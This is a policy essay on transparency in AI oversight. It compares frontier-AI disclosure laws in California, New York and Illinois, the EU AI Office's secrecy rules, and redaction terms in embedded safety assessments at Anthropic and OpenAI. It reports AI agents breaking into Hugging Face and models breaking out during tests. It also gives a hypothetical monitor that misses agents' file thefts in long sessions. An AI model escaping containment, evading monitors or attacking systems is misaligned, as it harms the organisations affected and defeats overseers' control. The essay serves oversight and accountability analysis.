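The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a large developer. If a company thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will discover an improper redaction, the expected penalty is at most $50,000. Bad publicity would add to the expected loss, but a company might still pay far more to keep a failed test out of the news.

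### How New York and Illinois differ

Two law firms describe the state laws differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonized and, in effect, a national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The laws' definitions are close to identical, and the differences are mostly in who can see which information.

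| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports, and when | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The emergency management agency and the attorney general, within 72 hours |
| Who receives summaries about internal use | Office of Emergency Services | The same new office | The emergency management agency |
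| May officials pass those summaries on? | The law doesn't expressly say so | Yes, to other government bodies | The law doesn't expressly say so |
| Annual report | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |
| Public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

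New York's governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explained that an earlier version would have given state officials the unredacted safety protocols. Officials could have checked redactions without suing. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, doesn't require developers to share them. It lets the new office consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks or to publish more, including information about what happened after an incident.

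New York's law may also contain a drafting error. It exempts reports on internal use filed under section 1421 from public-records requests, but developers must file those summaries under section 1422. California's law doesn't have this mismatch. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, because New York's law also says that developers submit the summaries confidentially, but a requester could argue that it doesn't apply.

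The new office must send its annual report to the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and to the chair and senior opposition member of each chamber's technology committee. That makes it harder for a majority to suppress an unfavorable report about an office run by a governor from its own party. New York and Illinois also charge developers for the cost of oversight, in shares that the state sets, so a company can't cut its overseer's funding by refusing to pay.

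### What the Illinois audit must disclose

Illinois was the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied with the law's publication and filing rules
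- any material departures from those rules, the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed

This is a compliance audit, so it won't assess whether a model is safe. The rules it covers include the ban on misleading statements, the duty to follow the company's own framework, the summaries about internal use and the limits on redaction. The auditor also gets the unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. So in Illinois, someone outside the company will regularly compare redacted documents with the originals and confidential summaries with the evidence behind them. Kwon and Casper found no such check in California's or New York's law.

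The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, impose confidentiality, and require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report that it has redacted itself. State officials also get the redacted copy, and if they ask to see the report, the law entitles them only to a redacted version. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to show the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

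If an Illinois auditor writes that the developer blacked out a failed test without a valid reason, the developer could black out that sentence too and call it a trade secret. The next year's auditor could object, because the redaction rule also applies to the published audit report, but the company may have hired a different firm by then. The attorney general could still investigate. The law exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain a full report sometimes.

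### Five developers and one incident

Anonymising a report works when it covers many companies. If five large developers file with California and the annual report mentions one serious incident, a reader with no other information would give each company a 20% chance of being the one involved.

Readers usually have other information. Suppose one of the five, company A, abruptly withdrew a model that year, and a company with a serious incident is ten times as likely to do this as one without. The probability that the incident was A's rises to 10 / (10 + 4), or about 71%. A competitor that knows it had no incident can rule itself out, which raises its estimate to 10 / (10 + 3), or about 77%. If the report also gives the month, or discloses that the incident involved internal use, readers may become almost certain it was A's. If they are wrong, A can't easily clear its name, because the office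 may not say whose incident it was.

Readers still learn nothing about the state's response. SB 53 requires the office to review the incident reports that developers submit but doesn't prescribe any further step. An office that called the company the same afternoon, asked for its logs and referred the case to the attorney general could publish the same sentence about an incident as an office that read the report and did nothing more. Readers therefore can't use that sentence to judge whether the office was diligent.

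The published count can hide neglect because it covers only incidents that the office has reviewed. If companies reported two incidents and officials left one report unread, the count would be one.

Statisticians often withhold very small counts to protect the people counted. If the office did that with so few developers, its report might be blank every year. Combining several years would hide the companies better, but the information would arrive too late to be much use. The problem is more serious for whistleblowers, whose reports the attorney general must also summarise each year. Few people at any company do this kind of work, so a single detail could identify an employee. SB 53 forbids the attorney general from including anything in the summary that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

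Publishing figures about the office itself would be safer and more useful, such as how many reports it received and reviewed, how many days it took to contact the company, and how many cases it referred. From "first contact after two days", readers would learn how quickly officials responded but almost nothing about which of the five companies had the incident. None of the three laws requires such figures, though New York and Illinois let the reporting office add whatever it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

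### Whether a scheduled report holds the office to account

An annual report required by law is harder to stop than voluntary reports like those CAISI reportedly paused. If California's office doesn't publish one, the public can see that it has broken the law, and legislators can call its director to a hearing. Even a bare count of incidents would improve on what companies offer. CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of 13 companies in a Stanford University study regularly produced incident reports.

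Under SB 53, though, the office could argue that its first report isn't late until the end of 2027. The law requires the office to produce the report "beginning January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter", while another agency must finish a different report "on or before" that date. Illinois, by contrast, sets a firm deadline.

Because the three states will collect nearly the same reports, outsiders will also be able to compare their public summaries. If New York reports two incidents and California reports one for about the same period, somebody should ask why. The difference may be harmless, since New York covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and the reporting periods may not match exactly. But one office may also have missed an incident, which neither summary would show by itself.

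The main objection is that these reports describe companies' incidents and not the state's own work, so they tell the public little about how well the state responds. That seems right to me about what the reports are required to contain, but a legislator who has the incident count can at least ask the director what the office did about each one. How much the public learns then depends on whether the legislator asks and whether the director answers in open session.

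### Filings and reports so far

Large developers should have been filing summaries about internal use with California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) throughout 2026, but the office's web page on the law doesn't show how many it has received or from whom. Its list of *Reports to the Legislature* had no entries for 2026 as of August. Cal OES hasn't missed a deadline, since its first incident report isn't due until 2027. New York and Illinois have no reports to publish yet.

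California may soon ask more of developers. In August 2026 OpenAI called on the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On November 18 his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California's officials start to enforce standards instead of just receiving summaries, they will make decisions that can favour or hurt particular companies, and the public will be even less able to judge their work from an anonymous count of incidents.

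## The European AI Office: professional secrecy and the right to documents

The American states mostly wait for developers to send them documents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the European Union's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models, and it can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company that refuses. Unlike CAISI and Britain's institute, it does not need companies' permission to examine their models. The Act still obliges it to keep their secrets, so the need for permission cannot be the only reason overseers stay silent. An outsider who wants to check the Office's work has to rely largely on the EU's general law on access to documents.

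### What companies file and what they publish

The Act's strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce its risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives the details, but companies need not sign it if they comply in another way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign.

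The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to share two main documents with the Office. One is the safety framework, which explains how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable and what safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. The company must finalize the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and show the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it.

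The model report covers a single model, including its risks and what the company did about them. The Office should receive it before the model goes on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). But the Code lets a company acting in good faith send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, by which time the model may have millions of users.

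The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of the two documents only "as necessary", in the words of LexBlog. Under the Code, that means when a summary is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and companies can leave out sensitive commercial information. They also don't have to summarize a model report if the model is at least about as safe as an earlier one that went through the full assessment. The company makes the first judgement on all of this, and one with an embarrassing report has a reason to decide that a summary isn't necessary. Europeans may sometimes learn more from California's mandatory transparency reports than from the Code.

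Even the Office receives little information about models that never leave the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a model report is due only when a model goes on the market, so for internal models the Office has to rely mainly on the general framework. Companies must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, but those reports come only after something has gone wrong.

### What the Office can demand, and since when

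Companies had to follow these rules from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Omnibus did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

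The Office can now demand the documents it needs to check compliance. If the documents aren't enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it.

A company that refuses to answer or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million. Even if the company thinks the Office has only a 5% chance of finding out, the expected fine could reach €30 million. The expected fine for a hidden failure under California's law is $50,000.

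### Article 78 and its exceptions

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It protects trade secrets, source code, classified information and national security. It also protects the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, so the Office can cite it to protect its own work as well as a company's information.

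Commission staff also have a duty of professional secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which continues after they leave their jobs. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), the EU's General Court set three conditions for information to count as a professional secret. It must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interest it protects must objectively deserve protection. The court held that a company's interest in hiding details of its own unlawful conduct does not deserve protection. This test is much harder for companies to meet than the American one after *Argus Leader*.

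Article 78 has exceptions. It does not protect trade secrets in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest. The first exception probably helps a reporter who already has a leaked document more than one who wants the Office to release it. Authorities may also issue warnings, and may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality, while the public gets documents such as a summary of a model's training content.

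Another clause requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary and to delete it once they no longer need it. This limits what a thief could steal from government computers, but it could also make the Office harder to judge years later. If the Office cleared a model and then deleted the developer's test logs, an inquiry into a later disaster might have only the Office's notes, which could show what officials concluded but not whether the evidence supported it.

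### Asking for a model report

Suppose a German journalist wants the report on a model that later broke into a hospital's computers. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents, and companies registered in the EU, a right to see documents that the Commission wrote or received. The journalist does not have to give a reason. An American reporter living in California has no such right, although the Commission may choose to answer.

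The Commission has 15 working days to reply to a request for documents, and can take 15 more in exceptional cases. Unless the answer is obvious, it must consult the developer. The developer can object but cannot veto disclosure, which is an improvement on a contract that requires the developer's consent. The Commission may then refuse the request on several grounds.

| Ground for refusal | What the Commission must establish | Can a public interest in disclosure outweigh it? |
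|---|---|---|
| Public security | Release would undermine security | No |
| Commercial interests | Release would undermine them | Yes |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | Release would undermine their purpose | Yes |
| Internal decision-making | Release would seriously undermine it | Yes |

An overseer that wants to keep a report about hacking secret can most easily cite security, because judges review decisions made on that ground only lightly. If the Commission cites commercial interests instead, it normally has to explain how releasing the document would harm the company, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not just hypothetical.

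For some files, such as those on mergers and cartels, the courts let the Commission presume that disclosure would cause harm without examining each document. The Commission could argue for the same presumption if it opened a formal case against a developer. A model report might therefore become harder to get once an investigation begins, when people would most want to read it.

The journalist can still win by showing an overriding public interest. The courts require specific circumstances, so a general appeal to transparency isn't enough. The break-in would help, since the report might reveal whether the developer had warned the Office about that ability. But the journalist has to make this argument without having read the report. Even if some passages stay secret, the Commission must release any parts that no exception covers.

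After a refusal, the journalist has 15 working days to ask the Commission to reconsider. If it refuses again, the journalist can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies free of charge and can read the withheld report, but can only recommend its release. The journalist can also hire a lawyer and sue in the General Court within about two months. A complaint to the Ombudsman doesn't extend that deadline, so anyone who waits for the Ombudsman's answer will often lose the chance to sue. If the journalist wins in court, EU judges can only annul the refusal, and the Commission then decides again, whereas an American judge can order an agency to hand over a record.

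The dispute over text messages between Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the head of Pfizer shows the limits of both remedies. In 2022 the Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission handled a journalist's request for the messages, but the Commission did not release them. In May 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal of a similar request from the *New York Times*, because the Commission had not credibly explained why it didn't have the messages. A judgment can't recover a record that officials failed to keep, which matters for the AI Office because it does much of its work in conversations with companies.

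### What the courts decided about drugs and weedkillers

PTC Therapeutics, a drug company, sued to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a study report on Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. The agency had already removed some passages, including batch numbers and details of laboratory methods. PTC argued that the agency should presume the whole report confidential. In January 2020 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the agency was free to examine the report's contents instead, and that a company that objected had to explain specifically how releasing a passage would harm it.

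The agency had decided in November 2015, and a temporary court order kept the report confidential during the case. An AI model would probably be obsolete by the end of such a lawsuit.

The European Food Safety Authority took the opposite position on glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. It refused a request from four members of the European Parliament for the methods and results sections of unpublished studies on whether glyphosate causes cancer. The General Court ruled for the members in March 2019. Under a 2006 regulation, the public interest in disclosure automatically overrides manufacturers' commercial interests when the information relates to emissions into the environment, and the judges held that such information includes the emissions' effects.

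An AI model that breaks into a server produces no emissions in this sense, so our journalist would have to win on the facts. The PTC ruling would help most if the Office wanted to publish and the developer objected. It would help much less if the Office preferred secrecy, because the ruling allows an agency to examine a document passage by passage but doesn't always require it to.

After the glyphosate dispute, the EU changed the law to require the food safety authority, from March 2021, to publish the studies that companies submit, except for listed kinds of information whose disclosure a company shows could significantly harm it. I think a similar rule for model reports would be better than leaving the courts to decide what to release from each one. It could make test results public and keep jailbreak methods secret, and developers would know before filing which parts would become public.

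### The first months of enforcement

For its first year the Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discussed with companies how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues a first tool of choice and says that they will continue, or even intensify, now that the Office can compel answers. But the dialogues didn't always keep the EU well informed. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

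The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, revealed requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic after it found that the documents they had volunteered about the summer's break-ins were insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), a spokesperson later said that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies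 had changed.

Outsiders therefore know whom the Office questioned about the break-ins and roughly what it asked, which is more than they know about CAISI's dealings with American developers. But these statements don't reveal what the companies answered. The Commission also declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). This information is hard to defend as a trade secret, and it would help outsiders work out which of the Act's duties apply.

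Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Legal experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models broke out during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risk.

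A formal decision would give outsiders reasons they could examine. But as Christoph explains, a company can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. If the Commission published the commitments without the evidence behind them, outsiders could not tell whether it had been strict enough.

### Companies' cooperation still matters

The Office's powers change who controls secrecy. A developer can't demand secrecy as a condition of handing over documents that the law requires, and the Commission decides whether to release them, subject to the courts. The European Commission's *Recital 167* justifies the Act's confidentiality rules by the need for "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities, and doesn't mention companies' candour.

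But officials still have to know what to ask for and understand the answer. Christoph says the unit supervising the riskiest models is small, and cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy group, for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. A small staff needs the company's engineers to explain how a test worked and what it might have missed. Pour Demain and other groups complained in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could reveal some of what companies leave out.

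Another EU body had to negotiate for access even after the Office got its powers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The American export order had cut ENISA off in June, as Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). When access came in September, a Commission spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with the company, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). This suggests that officials who want access quickly will still care about a company's goodwill, and that the American government can override both the officials and the company. ENISA doesn't have the AI Office's powers,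 so its case doesn't prove that those powers failed.

A company can also grant access that is too shallow to reveal much. The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to different standards in the Code.

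| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they get about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some of its internal workings | Substantial | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | Examine all its internals and retrain it | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

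Time matters as well. Apollo Research and Britain's institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose that 30% of models have some dangerous ability, and that evaluators detect it 40% of the time with AL1 access and 80% of the time with AL3. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability is still about 20% with AL1 and 8% with AL3. In both cases, the developer could truthfully report that outside experts had found no problem.

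The proposal covers outside evaluators in general, but the Office could use the same levels for its own tests. Deeper access would also give the Office more to keep secret, because evaluators would learn, for example, how to bypass a safety filter. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards such as non-disclosure agreements and on-site reading rooms. The Office could still publish the level of access and the number of days evaluators had for each model. An entry such as "AL1, four days" would be of almost no use to a hacker, and readers would know from it not to put much trust in a clean result.

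## Redacted public reports: the terms tried with outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The most detailed rules yet tried in AI for redacting public reports come from contracts between developers and private assessors. These assessors have no legal powers, and a developer that dislikes their work can decline to invite them back. Their contracts are still relevant to government oversight because they cover practical points that governments have mostly left vague, such as who may remove a passage, on what grounds, and what the assessor may tell readers about the removal.

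The newest contracts are for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with roughly an employee's access to its systems, staff and records. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting these assessments. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, identified this as the essay's main concession. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise.

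### Terms of the first engagements

Anthropic had already tried the idea on a small scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR evaluator spent three weeks there in March 2026, testing part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had planned to stay two days but spent six there, because OpenAI agreed to more visits after early drafts of their report left questions open.

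OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, although it plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

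| Engagement | Size and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | METR used the findings in a wider report that needed no company's approval |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days on site | Records of the agents' behaviour, but no chance to query the model involved | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work |
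| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally | One report, without results on internal-only models |

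Anthropic's September promise goes further than any of these. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access would be permanent, and Amodei offered the evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. A permanent team could check whether the company had fixed a problem, which a team that leaves after six days cannot do. But its members might come to adopt the company's views. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues outside the developer should review the team's findings.

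### One finding at four levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure, from none to a detailed report. An invented example shows what readers would gain at each level.

Suppose an assessor spends most of June testing the program that monitors a developer's internal agents. The assessor stages 60 thefts of confidential files, and the program misses 18 of them because it doesn't read very long sessions to the end. An engineer then tells the assessor that colleagues reported this weakness in April and a manager postponed the fix until after a product launch.

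| Level | What the public would read | What readers still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | That anyone had tested the program |
| A statement that the review occurred | The assessor's purpose, the developer's name and the dates in June | Whether the assessor found anything |
| A summary report | The program misses a significant share of thefts, the developer plans to repair it by August, and the assessor could not interview managers | How large the share was, how hard the tests were, and whether anyone already knew |
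| A detailed report | The 18 misses in 60 tests, how the assessor staged them, the main terms of the contract, and perhaps the April warning | The exact way past the program, if the developer removed it |

A bare statement that a visit took place could do harm, because some readers will take the visit as a sign that all is well. But it at least gives a reporter or legislator something to ask about.

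The summary reveals the problem, but its vagueness helps the developer. A statistician can work out from 18 misses in 60 independent tests that the true rate probably lies between about 20% and 43%, but can't do so from "a significant share". Charnock and colleagues also warn that the parties may argue over what belongs in a summary, and that there may be pressure to omit a near miss because nobody was harmed. In the example, no real thief had used the gap, so the developer could call the April warning a minor internal matter.

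The detailed report takes longer to prepare and is more likely to reveal sensitive information, but Charnock and colleagues still recommend one at least every quarter. They also recommend that the developer publish which recommendations it accepts and report its progress, so that readers could learn in the autumn whether the August repair had been made.

### The exit clause

A contract that promises a public report can still include what Charnock and colleagues call an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings altogether as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the engagement. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most likely to use it to block the findings the public most needs. The paper discusses the clause as an option but concludes that developers should guarantee not to block findings.

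Readers can learn something from a blocked report if they knew that one was coming. Suppose that 30% of assessments find a serious problem, and that developers block 60% of the reports on serious problems but only 5% of the others. In 1,000 assessments, they would block 180 reports with a serious finding and 35 without. A reader who hears that a developer has used its exit clause could be about 84% sure that the assessor had found something serious.

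That gives developers more reason to avoid using the clause than it first appears. But readers can draw this inference only if reports are normally published, so a cautious developer might prefer an agreement that never allows more than a statement.

### What the developer may cut

Amodei's proposal, as Charnock and colleagues report it, allows a developer to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. The developer may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. These grounds for removal are close to those in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws on developers' own documents, but here they apply to a report written by someone else.

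The weak point is the word "simply", because bad news about a safeguard is nearly always sensitive for other reasons too. In the example, thieves would like to know that the program misses 30% of thefts, and customers might leave if they knew. The developer could therefore cite security or commercial reasons for redacting a sentence that also embarrasses it.

One useful check on a redaction is to ask whether the developer would have removed the same passage if the result had been good. If a company would publish "the program caught all 60," it can hardly claim that the number of thefts caught is a trade secret. The check works less well for redactions made for security reasons, since a failure rate helps an attacker more than a perfect score does, at least until the developer fixes the problem.

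OpenAI had far broader redaction rights in the summer investigation. It could remove anything that was not already public, except the agreed description of the scope and terms. In the example, it could therefore remove the 18 misses, the reason for them and the April warning. Yet the evaluators' published report was detailed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, noted that METR's report quoted the models' reasoning word for word, whereas OpenAI's own report had almost none of it verbatim. OpenAI evidently chose not to use its rights in full. The whole industry also already knew about the incident, so a heavily redacted report would have looked terrible. A company would feel much less pressure over a weakness unknown to outsiders.

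The November agreements are narrower in some ways. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes OpenAI's right to see the report early and request cuts to intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything. Transluce keeps editorial control. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of management, but no one outside the OpenAI group takes part in the decision.

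Two other terms could remove much more than a few sentences from a public report. Under one, Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models, although it will give the committee an unredacted version. If the thefts in the example involved such a model, the public report could not mention them.

The other term bars Apollo Research from publishing what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The engineer's story about April would therefore stay out of the report unless Apollo found a dated message or OpenAI vouched for it. Leaving it out would make the developer look as if it had overlooked a flaw that a manager had chosen to accept. The rule is fair to the people involved because it keeps half-remembered office gossip out of a public document, but it also gives the company a lot of control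 over testimony against itself.

OpenAI also wants time to repair problems before anyone reads about them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that this was one of the principles the company proposed in September, and the November announcement includes "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols. Security researchers have long worked this way. But the delay needs a fixed limit, or a developer could keep a report private by never finishing the repair.

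### Telling readers what is missing

Apollo Research uses the term "meta-transparency" for its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. Apollo can say how a redaction affects its conclusions and how much it limits readers' ability to judge them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

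In the example, Apollo might write, "We asked the company to confirm when staff first learned of this weakness, and it declined." That sentence would reveal no trade secret, but readers would know what to ask next. Transluce has a similar right to report on its access. It will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

METR had been doing something like this for a year. When it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks in October 2025, it saw both the full and the redacted drafts. METR (2025) found Anthropic's cuts "justified on balance" by reasons the company had stated publicly. METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and again discussed the passages missing from the public version.

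METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI that automates AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had a version with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each place where a conclusion depends on evidence that readers can't see, and it comments separately on the redactions.

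So a sceptical reader can tell which parts of the review to check against the public text and which to take on trust. METR (2026) also published both its original review and an updated one, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. An appendix explains how the two reviews differ, so readers can see how METR's opinion changed.

The method is weaker when omissions are not marked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that, except where it notes otherwise, METR left out no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the report also leaves out some supporting context without flagging each omission. Readers don't know where these omissions are and have to take METR's word that they are harmless.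 That may be reasonable, given that the companies had no power to approve the report, but it means readers are judging METR rather than the evidence.

A standard form would make omissions easier to spot. If an assessor forgot to mention that the company chose the test questions, which is easy to do in ordinary prose, readers would see an empty field. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template with fields for what the assessor tested and how, the level of access, the time and computing power available, pay, and conflicts of interest. Transluce plans to use a similar standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

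These terms are useful only if there is an outside review to describe. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request a review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

### Developers' worries and critics' complaints

Developers have good reasons to be careful about these arrangements. An evaluator working in the office will overhear things that have nothing to do with safety, perhaps including an expensive training method. Sharing documents may also make them easier to obtain for someone who sues the company. Charnock and colleagues mention board minutes and incident reports as examples. Redacting the public report doesn't reduce that risk, so a company's lawyers may prefer not to hand over the documents, which would leave the assessor with less to report.

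A developer that hosts assessors and publishes their findings will look worse than a rival that hosts none, even if the rival's monitoring is far weaker. Rules that apply to every developer would reduce this disadvantage. Until such rules exist, assessors will probably have to accept some redaction rights to get any access at all.

OpenAI's critics accept much of this, but object that the company promised something else. In September, Altman had spoken of "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.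 Staff may be wary even of approved conversations after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni raised this worry with OpenAI's oversight committees in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

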